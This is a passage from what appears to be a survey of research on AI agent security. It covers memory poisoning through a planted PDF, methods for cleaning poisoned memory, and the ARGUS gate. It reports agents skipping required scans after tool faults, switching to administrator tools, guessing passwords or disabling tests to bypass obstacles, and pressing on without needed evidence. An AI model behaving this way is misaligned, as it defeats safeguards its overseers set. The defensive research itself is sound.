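*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a single document can poison an agent's memory. On 30 May, a user asks an agent to review a PDF about a new supplier. An attacker has added a payment procedure to the PDF that is valid only until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure as a supplier preference but leaves out the end date, so on 13 July it pays an invoice to an obsolete account.

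An obvious repair is to restore an earlier copy of the memory, but this works only if the copy was made before the poisoning. The copy from 15 June already contains the false preference. Restoring the clean copy from 29 May would remove it, but would also erase six weeks of accurate notes. The user may not know when the false preference was added, since it can sit in memory for weeks before it does any harm.

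Deleting only the false preference would avoid that loss, but the agent may already have copied it elsewhere.

### Copies that outlive a deletion

Agents condense conversations into summaries, build search indexes of their notes, and save plans and reusable procedures called skills. In the supplier example, the account number might remain in a summary of the supplier's terms or in a plan for paying July's invoices. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), which presents a system for repairing agent memory, notes that summaries, cached outputs and skills can stay visible after someone removes the memory they came from.

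*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) measured how well cleanup removes information that an agent was supposed to forget. Deleting the stored record made no difference, because the information survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache. A method that tracked the copies and recomputed only the affected work removed the information as completely as a full reset, but recomputed 133 tokens instead of 1,235.

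Other tests found smaller leaks. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an audit of agents that kept summaries of key facts. After the auditors deleted only the raw records, the worst-affected part of memory had residue scores of 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another.

Copies of poisoned memory can also shape what an agent learns next. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of agents that learned new skills from earlier ones. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the agents' lost performance. Removing all the skills derived from them as well recovered more, but not all of it.

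Deleting every derived memory can be expensive, though. Lin and colleagues report tests of LinEra, a system that counts everything the agent could see while writing a summary as a source of that summary. The amount lost depended on how much each summary covered:

| Length of conversation summarised at once | Derived memories lost after forgetting 1% of turns | Question-answering score before and after |
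|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 to 13.8 |
| Four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 to 30.7 |

The scores are from before the system rebuilt any of the lost summaries. They suggest that developers can greatly reduce the work of later cleanup by keeping summaries short.

Deletion can also fail for more mundane reasons. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for sending commands to different memory systems. Cognee, one of these systems, does not expose the identifier needed to delete a single entry, so a deletion request sent through memorywire does nothing. In Hermes, deletion works but takes effect late, because Hermes copies its built-in memory into the model's instructions at the start of a session and does not update that copy until the next one. A deleted entry can therefore keep influencing the agent for the rest of the session.

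### Removing the poison and keeping the rest

MemSecBench, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, follows poisoned memories from when an agent saves them to an attempted cleanup. Its 310 cases cover coding and science, daily life and office work. The researchers ran every case on 24 configurations, combining two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models.

Each case has three stages. In the Write stage, the agent encounters the attacker's content during an ordinary task and may save it. In the Execute stage, a user unaware of the attack requests a related task, and the benchmark checks whether the memory leads to harm. In the Forget stage, the agent tries to clean its memory. The Execute and Forget stages start from separate copies of the same poisoned memory, so the cleanup does not depend on whether the attack succeeded.

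| Stage | What the benchmark checks | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Write | The agent makes a change to its memory | 91.1% of all cases |
| Write | The false content is in memory afterwards | 84.2% of all cases |
| Execute | A later task retrieves it | 76.1% of all cases |
| Execute | The agent relies on it | 53.7% of all cases |
| Execute | The attack causes the intended harm | 50.3% of all cases |
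| Forget | The agent removes or neutralises the poison | 86.3% of poisoned cases |
| Forget | Every required good memory survives | 62.5% of poisoned cases |

The agent receives a general request to check its memory against authoritative project files, then delete or correct only what it confirms to be unsafe. The request does not identify the false entry, so removing it in 86.3% of cases is a good result. An agent without reliable files to compare against would probably do worse.

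Only 56.1% of the cleanups removed the poison and kept the good memories. In another 30.2%, the agent removed the poison but also lost good memories. In 6.4%, it kept the good memories but left the poison in place, and in the remaining 7.3% it failed at both. A cleanup fails the test for good memories if it loses even one required memory, so the 62.5% pass rate doesn't mean that agents lost more than a third of what they knew.

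The results varied greatly between configurations. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the share of poisoned cases in which the agent removed the poison and kept every good memory was:

| Memory system | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's built-in memory | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-MEM was the best choice for OpenClaw and the worst for Hermes, so a developer can't judge a memory system apart from the agent that uses it. OpenClaw did better than Hermes in all twelve comparisons that used the same model and type of memory. Chen and colleagues compared complete systems, so the difference could come from the agents or from the software connecting them to memory.

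They ran each case once per configuration and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models under test, to judge most of the checkpoints. It agreed with two human annotators on about 91% of 500 sampled records. More importantly, the benchmark checks whether the poison is still in memory after cleanup but does not give the agent another task, so it does not show whether the agent has stopped acting on the poison.

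### A score that penalises doing nothing and deleting everything

PurgeBench, a smaller benchmark by Munirathinam, plants 30 poisoned entries in an agent's memory and tests ways of removing them. It combines three measures, each from 0 to 1, into a single score for recovery completeness:

*RC* = [2 × *ER* × *UR* / (*ER* + *UR*)] × *RR*

- *ER*, eradication, measures how much of the poison the repair removes.
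- *UR*, utility retention, measures how much useful memory remains.
- *RR*, re-emergence resistance, measures how well the repair keeps the poison from coming back.

The part in brackets is the harmonic mean of eradication and retained utility, which is low if either is low. A repair that scores 0.9 for eradication, 0.6 for retained utility and 0.8 for resistance to re-emergence has a harmonic mean of 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.72 and a final score of 0.72 × 0.8 = 0.576. Doing nothing scores zero because it removes no poison, and wiping the memory scores zero because nothing useful remains.

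The best of seven cleanup procedures scored 0.64. It used provenance, a record of where each memory came from, to delete everything from untrusted sources. This removed four of the five classes of poison. In the fifth, the attacker's instruction was part of an otherwise accurate memory from a trusted source. No automatic procedure removed the instruction without also destroying the accurate part, so memorywire's recovery tool sets these memories aside for a person to review.

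Content detectors from OWASP Agent Memory Guard, an open-source security tool, scored only 0.036. They look for signs of malicious instructions and leaked secrets, but the poison in PurgeBench consisted of plausible false statements. A wrong account number for a supplier, for example, looks as ordinary as the right one.

Provenance labels help with cleanup only if they record the original source. In the supplier example, a later purge can find the false preference if the agent labels it as coming from the PDF. If the label names only the agent that saved it, the preference looks as trustworthy as the agent's other notes.

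Munirathinam concludes that provenance and rollback are the effective ways to recover from this kind of poisoning. The 0.64 score supports the claim about provenance, but *memorywire* reports no separate score for rollback. Munirathinam built both the benchmark and the memory system it tests, and acknowledges that the result is therefore a self-evaluation. There were only 30 poisoned entries, so the large gap between provenance and content detectors is more informative than the exact scores.

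### Correcting the agent but leaving the memory

A user who notices a mistake may tell the agent to stop making it. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested such corrections on agents with poisoned memories that led them to choose a risky tool over a safe one. After an agent had used the risky tool, the researchers corrected the agent in the conversation and then gave it more tasks. The agents went back to the risky tool in every trial, with all three models and both frameworks. Agents without the poisoned memory never chose the risky tool.

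The correction failed because it left the stored entry unchanged, and later tasks retrieved that entry. These trials took place within one session, so the correction was still in the conversation when the agents relapsed. In a new session, the agent would see the correction only if it had saved it.

Adding harmless memories did not help much either. With 100 of them beside one poisoned entry, agents still chose the risky tool in 91.7% to 100% of trials, depending on the model. Storing the developer's rules separately from user preferences, and telling the model that the rules take priority, worked better but unevenly. The rate of risky choices fell to 2.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in LangChain's framework but stayed at 100% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in another framework, LlamaIndex.

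All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow corrections more reliably. However, the memory-poisoning attacks in MemSecBench caused harm in half of all cases with more recent models.

### Repairs that rebuild good memories

Uyar's *Selective Revocation and Replay* proposes a way to rebuild the useful memories that are destroyed when poisoned memory is repaired. Once someone has identified a source as suspicious, the method withdraws every memory derived from it and reruns only the steps that wrote those memories, without the suspicious input. Resetting the memory or deleting the poisoned source is simple, but neither rebuilds the useful memories.

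In one test, a malicious file contained an instruction for a travel assistant to consult a restricted document about reimbursements. The assistant saved this instruction, along with a contractor's correct reimbursement limit. The repair withdrew four stored items and reran two steps. Afterwards, the assistant used the public travel policy again and still remembered the limit.

Uyar compared the method with simpler repairs on eight sequences of tasks:

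| Repair | Does the attack still work? | Accuracy on remembered facts | Model calls after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0 | 8 |
| Full reset | No | 0 | 8 |
| Deleting the poisoned source | No | 0 | 8 |
| Rolling back and rerunning everything since | No | 0.75 | 17 |
| Selective replay | No | 0.75 | 9 |

Selective replay kept as much as a full rollback while using about half the resources. This comparison used simple programmed rules in place of a language model. A test with a language model, Qwen2.5 14B, covered only two of the sequences. The attack persisted in all six runs without a repair and in none of the six with selective replay.

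The savings also disappeared when the agent kept its memory as one continually updated summary. Good and bad information were then too closely mixed to rerun separately, so the method did a full rollback every time. Uyar's argument that the repair removes all influence of the poison holds only if the records of where memories came from are complete, the list of suspicious sources misses nothing, and steps give the same result when repeated. Language models often give different results when a step is repeated.

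Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, extend the repair from the memory to the work that relied on it. Their method, which they call dependency-guided rollback repair, has four main steps:

1. It traces everything that depends on the false memories, including claims, plans, tool calls and other memories. This is the set *A*₀.
2. It finds the part of *A*₀ that also has support from an unaffected source. This is the set *P*, which the repair keeps.
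3. It deletes the false memories and stops the agent from relying on unsupported results, *A* = *A*₀ \ *P*. It also sets aside derived memories in *A* that still contain a false detail.
4. It reruns the affected steps that the final answer needs.

In one shopping task, a poisoned memory listed a store's price as $88.67 instead of $63.99, so the agent recommended a competitor at $66.95. Deleting the memory was not enough, because the agent also had to compare the prices again. The repair that Wang and colleagues tested reran the comparison, and the agent then recommended the cheaper store. All the methods they compared it with failed.

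The second step can keep too much, because it preserves a whole plan even if a single unaffected source supports only part of it. For example, a travel plan with a destination and a budget would survive if an unaffected source supported only the destination.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o on 150 tasks in shopping, travel and customer support. They counted a task as recovered if the agent corrected its answer. To measure recurrence, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. The final column below combines the two results into an estimate of the share of all tasks that recovered and stayed correct.

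| Repair | Recovered | Recurred among recovered tasks | Good memories kept | Model calls per task | Recovered and stayed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reset | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 | About 33% |
| Deleting the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 | About 19% |
| Repair planned by a language model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 | About 68% |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 | About 63% |
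| Dependency-guided repair, rerunning nearly all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 100% | 24.0 | About 78% |

Dependency-guided repair corrected the most answers, but model-planned repair produced slightly more lasting corrections. Rerunning nearly every step produced the most lasting corrections but took about four times as many model calls. The ranking also depended on the model. With Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B, recurrence was lower with dependency-guided repair than with model-planned repair.

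Wang and colleagues counted a recurrence if the false information came back, but also if the fresh agent left out a fact that the answer needed. Such omissions probably explain most of the recurrences after a full reset. Only 42 of the 150 tasks involved poison. The dependency-guided method recovered 34 of these, and none recurred. The highest recurrence rate, 78.1%, was for outdated memories that the agent had failed to delete or update, an ordinary fault that can occur without an attacker.

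The 150 tasks barely tested the removal of copies. Of the 143 derived memories that were candidates for being set aside, 141 had support from another source, and the method set aside none. Another test used 50 tasks that all involved poisoned memory, usually several false memories that reinforced one another. The method recovered 68.0% of these tasks, compared with 6.0% for a full reset and 10.0% for deleting the retrieved memories. The problem recurred in 5.9% of the recovered tasks.

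Wang and colleagues, like Uyar, told the repair system which memories or sources were bad. An organisation would first have to find them, and MemSecBench suggests that agents can't do this reliably by themselves.

### When a restore undoes the cleanup

Suppose the user in the supplier example deletes the false preference on 14 July, then rolls the agent back on 20 July to a checkpoint from 10 July. The false preference returns if the checkpoint includes the agent's memory, as in CrewAI, but not if the preference was kept in LangGraph's separate store. Because that store is separate, a rollback cannot remove poisoned memories from it either.

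An attacker who can provoke a rollback could deliberately bring poisoned memory back. No experiment in this section tested such an attack. The deletion studies and MemSecBench concern incomplete cleanup, and the agents in *From Storage to Steering* relapsed because nobody had removed the poisoned entry. Wang and colleagues measured recurrence after a repair, without restoring an older copy of the memory. PurgeBench scores resistance to re-emergence, but *memorywire* reports no test in which an attacker triggers a restore.

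The closest demonstration is the Hermes case described earlier, where a rollback brought back infected project files after the agent had cleaned them. The case involved files instead of memory, but it shows that a restore can undo a cleanup. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks through agent skills, has a category for attacks designed to interfere with rollback or cleanup, so researchers already treat such interference as a separate threat.

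Lin and colleagues propose a rule that would prevent deleted memories from returning. In simplified notation, a rollback at time *t* to an earlier time *t*₀ should produce

*restored memory* = *P*ₜ(*M*(*t*₀)),

where *M*(*t*₀) is the memory as it was at *t*₀, and *P*ₜ applies every deletion and access restriction in force at time *t*. In the supplier example, the framework would restore the memory from 10 July and then delete the false preference again before the agent resumed. As with used approvals, it would need to keep the list of deletions outside the checkpoint.

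They also propose a test in which an evaluator asks an agent the same set of questions before deleting a piece of information, after deleting it, and after restoring an older snapshot. The deletion passes if the probability that a question reveals the information is no higher than a limit *ε* chosen in advance. A finite set of questions can only estimate this probability. If 300 independent questions revealed nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

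Reapplying deletions removes only the copies that someone has found. If the old checkpoint also contains a summary with the supplier's false account number, deleting the original preference again leaves the summary in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, therefore recommends that anyone who claims to have repaired an agent list the copies they repaired and tested, and those they could not reach.

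## Agents that drop safeguards after a tool fails

An agent can also recover from a failed tool call without restoring anything. It often looks for another way to finish the task, and the new route may leave out a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to upload a report to an outside service. The workflow requires it to scan the report for sensitive information, confirm that it has permission, and then upload the file. If the scanning service is down, the agent could find another scanner, or it could switch to a different upload tool and send the report unscanned. The user gets the upload either way, but the second route is a protection loss because it skips the scan.

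The attacker in this study can only make a protection service fail temporarily. They cannot change the user's request, the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions or the records that prove a check took place, and they cannot start the upload themselves. They don't need to tell the agent to skip the scan, because the agent is trying to finish the task and the failed scan is blocking it. Filters that look for malicious instructions don't help because the attack doesn't use any.

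An ordinary outage can have the same effect. Agents often depend on services they share with other users, so Ma and colleagues consider deliberate disruption plausible. Their evidence comes from faults they introduced in a test environment.

### What happened in 756 runs

Ma and colleagues wrote twelve tasks, four each on file changes, uploads and database queries. The agent had to keep a copy of the original before changing or deleting a file, scan the file and confirm its permission before an upload, and validate its access before a database query. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of three conditions: no faults, random faults, and faults aimed at the protection service. Ma and colleagues judged the runs by the actual files, uploads and queries, not by what the agents said they had done.

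| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Lost protection | Lost it after a fault | Lost it without a fault as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 251 | 84 (33.5%) | – | 84 (33.5%) |
| Random faults | 247 | 92 (37.2%) | 9 (3.6%) | 83 (33.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 123 (49.4%) | 41 (16.5%) | 82 (32.9%) |

In 50 runs, agents dropped a safeguard after a fault, and in 39 of those they still completed the task. A company that checks only whether the work got done would have counted those 39 as successes. Agents encountered random and targeted faults at different rates, which explains part of the gap between the two, so the table does not show how much more dangerous a single targeted fault is.

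The first row shows that a third of runs lost protection even when every service was working, because the agent skipped the check or did it in a way that did not count. The last column shows almost the same share in all three conditions. Targeted faults therefore added about 16 percentage points to the one-third baseline, so the 49.4% figure alone overstates what an attacker gains by disrupting a scanner.

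The baseline also points to a weakness in the setup. The workflow's instructions required a scan, but the upload tool would accept an unscanned file. Either kind of failure is much less of a risk for an organisation whose upload service refuses unscanned files.

### Models that forget the check and models that never make it

The effect varied widely between models. Compared with fault-free runs, targeted faults raised the rate of protection loss by 58.3 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen Plus, 27.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four models showed no clear increase, but for different reasons. DeepSeek Flash kept its protection in all 36 runs with targeted faults. GPT-4.1 mini also never dropped a safeguard after a fault, but it had worked without protection from the start in 25 of 36 runs and completed no tasks with protection in place.

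These two models would both get a perfect score on a test that counted only safeguards dropped after a fault. A developer choosing a model needs to know how often it finishes the task with every safeguard intact, which Ma and colleagues call protected completion.

With targeted faults, agents dropped the safeguard in 9.5% of file tasks, 17.9% of uploads and 22.2% of database queries. The individual task on which they dropped it most often, in 6 of 21 runs, was uploading a bundle they had to put together from other files. Each task had only 21 runs per condition, so the ranking of individual tasks could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

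### Repeated faults

In a second experiment, Ma and colleagues ran four of the models 1,296 times on the same tasks and varied three things: how many times the protection service failed, how it described the failure, and whether the agent could verify the result with a digital signature. The number of failures mattered a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another:

| Runs in which the agent dropped a safeguard, out of 36 | One failure | Two failures | Three failures |
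|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7 | 16 | 20 |
| Qwen Plus | 13 | 10 | 11 |

Going from one failure to three raised the rate at which DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped the safeguard by 36.1 percentage points (95% interval 16.7 to 55.6). Qwen Plus encountered the failing service in only 11 of its 36 runs in the three-failure condition. It dropped the safeguard after the first failure in all 11, so the later failures made no difference and its steady rate is not evidence of resilience.

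*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents become less careful as more of their tool calls fail. The researchers gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with six tools, any of which could do the job. Three of the tools had limited permissions and three had broader ones, such as administrator access or the power to skip validation. GPT-5.2 used a broader tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Switching to a tool that skips validation resembles what Ma and colleagues observed, although Yang and colleagues did not measure whether a required check had failed.

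In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test and added a fault-free comparison for the smaller models. Without failures, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B chose a broader tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks, respectively. When each limited tool failed on its first call, they turned to a broader tool before trying all the limited ones in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks. Every limited tool would have worked on a second call.

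### Agents that see the warning and carry on

An agent might drop a safeguard because it misunderstands what the failure means. Ma and colleagues tested this by having the protection service report the same failure in three ways, and found that clearer wording made little difference overall. Agents dropped the safeguard in 43 of 143 runs when the service reported a failure, 44 of 143 when it called the check incomplete, and 48 of 142 when it gave the status as unknown.

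Signed evidence gave the agents a result they could verify. It helped DeepSeek Flash, which lost protection in 6 of 36 runs when the status was unknown and in none with the signed result. GPT-4o mini did not improve, losing protection in 12 of 36 runs without the evidence and 13 of 34 with it. In 68 runs across the experiment, agents verified that the required protection was missing and then acted without it.

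In all 314 cases of a dropped safeguard, the model received the failure message and wrote a new response before it took the risky action, so the action had not been queued before the tool failure was reported. The model completed the task in 284 of these cases.

Newer models show a similar gap between what they find out and what they do. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on software repairs interrupted by a fault in the environment. When only outside help could fix the fault, agents collected enough evidence to recognise the problem in 98.6% of runs, usually within eight steps. Some then tried to get around the obstacle, for example by guessing passwords or disabling tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash did this in 18.0% of such runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4.1%. Every unsafe request detected for these faults came after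 the agent had enough evidence to stop.

In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), Lin, Cao and colleagues withheld from each of 43 tasks one decisive record that the agent needed before acting. Three agents still acted in 46.5% to 53.5% of the runs they completed. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety had no clear effect. Oddly, the agents acted less often when the requester claimed to have already checked the missing record. The claim may have drawn attention to the gap, but the experiment can't show why it had this effect.

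### Would current models do better?

The models Ma and colleagues tested, GPT-4o mini (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025), are well behind the frontier. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), a test of coding-agent teams from the same month as their study, uses GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Teams of frontier models in that test obtained the code owner's approval in at least 92.8% of runs, which suggests that newer models are good at following an explicit approval step when nothing goes wrong.

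Agents are less dependable when they have to work out for themselves what to check. In another part of their study, Lin and colleagues gave agents tasks with one consequential action, such as a refund, and introduced no faults. Of the runs in which the agent attempted the action, it did so before gathering all the required evidence in 38.8% with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 45.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Across ten combinations of model and framework, the rate ranged from 37% to 67%. The required evidence included ordinary facts, such as whether a charge was a duplicate, so these figures can't be compared directly with Ma and colleagues' 33.5%. But they make it unlikely that the baseline was high only because the models were old.

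When Lin and colleagues described a proposed action and asked whether it should go ahead, the same two models answered correctly at least 94% of the time. They could recognise an unjustified action when asked about it, but often did not check whether an action was justified during a task.

There is little direct evidence on how the latest models respond when a safeguard fails. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety benchmark set in professional workspaces, records one case in which GPT-6 Astra tried to inspect a program file, got an error and ran the file anyway. This case shows that the behaviour still occurs, but not how often. More reasoning may not fix it. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares reasoning models with non-reasoning versions from the same families. The reasoning versions changed course more often after a fault, but they recognised fewer faulty results as problems and recovered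 no better.

In Parkinson and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned to a broader tool too early in only 1.5% of tasks. But it usually tried each limited tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, so it completed just 19.9% of the tasks even though a second try would have worked.

Instructions can delay an agent's switch to a tool with broader permissions without preventing it. When Parkinson and colleagues told Qwen3-30B to prefer the fewest permissions and labelled each tool's privilege level, the share of tasks in which it switched too early fell from 63.4% to 6.8%. However, it still used a broader tool at some point in 67.5% of tasks, usually after every limited tool had failed once. They conclude that such measures should complement, not replace, enforcement outside the model.

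### How ARGUS keeps a requirement in force

Ma and colleagues' defence, ARGUS, is software that sits between the agent and its tools. It lets the agent change its plan freely but prevents it from changing the list of required protections.

The organisation first writes rules that say what must be true before each kind of sensitive action. For an upload, the file must have passed a scan and the agent must have permission to send it. The rules do not name a particular scanner. When the agent proposes an action *a*, ARGUS works out which requirements are still outstanding:

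*U* = { *o* ∈ *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) : evidence *E* does not satisfy *o* in state *s* }.

- *O*(*P*, *a*, *s*) is the set of requirements that the rules *P* impose on action *a* in the current state *s*.
- *E* is the trusted evidence collected so far.
- *U* is what remains to be done, and the action can go ahead only if *U* is empty.

The agent's plan does not appear in the formula, so a new plan cannot remove a requirement. If the scanner fails after the agent has obtained permission, the permission still counts and the scan is still required.

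ARGUS also ties each piece of evidence to the exact thing it concerns. A scan result for an upload records who is acting, the file's location, a hash of its contents and the destination, so editing the file later invalidates the scan. Calling a protection tool does not count as evidence by itself. For a file change, for example, ARGUS checks for a separate copy that matches the original byte for byte, regardless of which program made it.

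When an agent's usual method fails, it can submit a new plan to ARGUS for a trial run. ARGUS copies the relevant files and evidence, carries out the plan on the copies one step at a time, and rejects it if any step lacks a required protection. For example, if the backup service is down, a plan to copy a file and then edit it passes. A plan to edit the file first and then copy it would also produce a backup file, but ARGUS rejects it because the original contents would be lost. For database plans, ARGUS only checks the query against an empty database with the same structure.

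ARGUS gives each plan that passes its trial a single-use identifier, valid only for the state in which the plan was tested. When the agent submits the identifier, ARGUS compares the current state with the tested one and refuses the plan if anything relevant has changed. Otherwise, it repeats the trial and checks the requirements again immediately before each real action. Ordinary tool calls go through the same final check, so the agent can't avoid it by skipping the planning feature. If a step fails, ARGUS stops the remaining steps and reports what has already happened.

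### Blocking with and without guidance

Ma and colleagues tested ARGUS in 864 runs across GPT-4o mini, Qwen Plus, DeepSeek Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In half the runs, the first three calls to the protection service failed. They compared three groups of agents. One had no defence, one received only a generic refusal when ARGUS blocked an action, and one was also told which conditions were missing and how to meet them. All three groups had the same tools, including legitimate alternatives to the protection service.

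All 97 protection losses occurred among the agents with no defence, and none occurred in the 576 runs with ARGUS. Ma and colleagues point out that a correctly built gate should produce this result, so it confirms that the gate worked in these tasks but is little evidence of how well it would work in a large company's systems.

When the service failed, the undefended agents again completed many tasks without the safeguards intact. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 of its tasks, but only 19 with the safeguards intact. Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36, but only 7 with them intact.

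Blocking alone stopped the unsafe actions but left some agents stuck. GPT-4o mini finished 9 of 35 tasks under blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. In matched comparisons, DeepSeek Flash gained 22.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 36.1) and GPT-4o mini gained 30.6, though the GPT-4o mini result is less certain because its interval reached zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro already finished nearly everything under blocking alone, and Qwen Plus improved only a little.

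In one database task, the undefended agent ran its query after an incomplete access check. The blocked agent gave up. The agent with guidance completed the task safely by using an equivalent check and a restricted, read-only view of the data.

Most of this benefit probably came from the guidance and very little from the trial runs on copies. ARGUS accepted only 23 tested plans in the experiment, and the agents carried out 21 of them. The planning feature may help more in longer workflows, but this experiment does little to justify its added complexity.

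*AgentVisor* (2026), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in data, uses guidance for the same reason. Its designers found that strict blocking often made tasks fail even when a safe alternative existed, so AgentVisor tells the agent which rule it broke, why, and what it may still do. It then lets the agent revise the tool call once.

When there is no safe alternative, an agent needs an acceptable way to stop. Chen and colleagues gave their coding agents a tool for handing a blocked task to a person. In paired runs where outside help was necessary, the tool reduced the share of runs with an unsafe request after the agent had enough evidence from 3.89% to 0.68%. One small drawback was that in ten runs with a temporary fault, agents handed over the task when another try would have worked. The tool can reduce attempts to get around a safeguard, but it can't replace a gate because agents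 can ignore it.

### Permission that ends before the action

An agent may lose a permission between planning an action and taking it. For example, a manager might withdraw access to a database while the agent waits for the scanner to recover. This differs from the reused approvals described earlier because the agent may be using the permission for the first time.

Ma and colleagues compared two versions of ARGUS on 448 scripted cases involving files, uploads, databases and payments. The static version treated the agent's authority as fixed for the session, while the live version rechecked it with the host system at each sensitive action. Both versions rejected forged evidence, repeated plans and outdated scan results in every case.

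The two versions differed on 112 actions for which the agent's authority was out of date. In some, the permission had expired or the organisation had withdrawn it. In others, the permission now belonged to someone else or covered something different, the policy had changed, or the authorisation service was not responding. The live version rejected all 112 actions, while the static version rejected none. The live version still allowed legitimate recovery in all 16 cases where the authority remained valid.

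The static version predictably failed because it had no check for these changes. Its failure shows that carefully checking the file, the scan and the plan does not make up for outdated permission information. A developer could easily miss this, since the static version passed every other test.

The payment cases also show how narrow a permission can be. When the fee on a payment changed from 20 to 21, ARGUS required a new approval even though the higher fee was within the allowed limit. Ma and colleagues added payments without changing ARGUS's shared code, but they had to write a new component to define the payment rules. The cases used a local database in place of a bank, and a script chose every step after the first fault, so they do not show how a language model would behave or how quickly news of a withdrawn permission would reach all parts of a large organisation.

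### Actions that bypass the gate

ARGUS protects only the actions that pass through it. If an agent can send files another way, such as through a general-purpose command line that ARGUS does not control, the scan requirement does not apply. The organisation has to find every such path and either close it or route it through ARGUS. It also has to write the rules correctly, because ARGUS will allow an upload without a scan unless the rules require one.

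The final check works only if nothing changes between the check and the action. On a single computer, ARGUS can keep that interval short or lock the file. This is harder for a payment or upload that involves several independent systems, and Ma and colleagues do not claim to cover such cases.

An attacker can still delay the report by keeping every approved scanner down, because ARGUS will correctly hold it back until it can be scanned. A delay is usually better than sending the report unscanned, but a hospital or payment company may need a person who can authorise an exception in an emergency.

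## Retry loops that run up costs

An agent may keep calling a scanner that is down. Each failed call returns an error message to the model, which processes the whole conversation again and generates another request. The task makes no progress in this retry loop, and each attempt costs more than the last because the added requests and errors lengthen the conversation, and model providers charge for input text as well as output.

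### Why the cost grows with the square of the retries

Suppose the conversation contains *P* tokens at the first call, and each failed attempt adds *T* tokens. The first call reads *P* tokens, the first retry reads *P* + *T*, and the second reads *P* + 2*T*. After *r* retries, the model has read a total of

(*r* + 1) × *P* + [*r*(*r* + 1) / 2] × *T* tokens.

The second part is the sum *T* + 2*T* + … + *rT*, which grows with the square of *r*. With a starting conversation of 4,000 tokens and 1,000 more per failure, the totals are:

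| Retries | Input tokens in the last call | Total input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 14,000 | 99,000 |
| 20 | 24,000 | 294,000 |
| 40 | 44,000 | 984,000 |
| 80 | 84,000 | 3,564,000 |

Doubling the retries from 40 to 80 multiplies the token total by 3.6, and the factor for each doubling approaches four as the loop gets longer. If the errors had not stayed in the conversation, 80 retries would have used only 324,000 tokens.

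The bill usually grows more slowly than the token count, because many providers charge less for text they have recently processed. Every model's maximum input length eventually stops the growth, but a framework that shortens old messages to stay under it can keep the loop going.

A failed attempt left in the conversation may also make the next one more likely to fail. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models this effect as a higher error rate and proves that clearing the conversation before a retry reduces the number of attempts needed. The proof assumes the effect exists, so it doesn't show how strong it is in practice.

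Deleting old tool results saves money but can make agents fail tasks that depend on them. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared keeping old results in full, summarising them and deleting them, using two model providers. Keeping them in full cost 21% to 36% more than the other two methods. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with summaries completed 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with the other, while agents with deleted results completed only 2 of 12 with each.

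### Overruns that users have reported

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets from the public issue trackers of 21 projects. Another 47 entries mostly record missing spending controls that users had requested or developers had acknowledged. Retry loops were the largest of eight groups across all 110 entries, with 27 entries from 12 frameworks. Two people independently sorted the entries into groups and agreed only moderately, so the count of 27 is approximate.

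The largest loss a user reported was about $2,150. Khan looked for projects that already had such complaints, so the reports show that overruns happen in multiple independent projects but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

### Limits that miss the loop

Most agent frameworks let developers limit the number of steps, but the limit can fail to cover some loops. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that analyzes a project's source code without running it. It traces every path by which a result can lead back to another model or tool call, then checks whether a limit covers that path.

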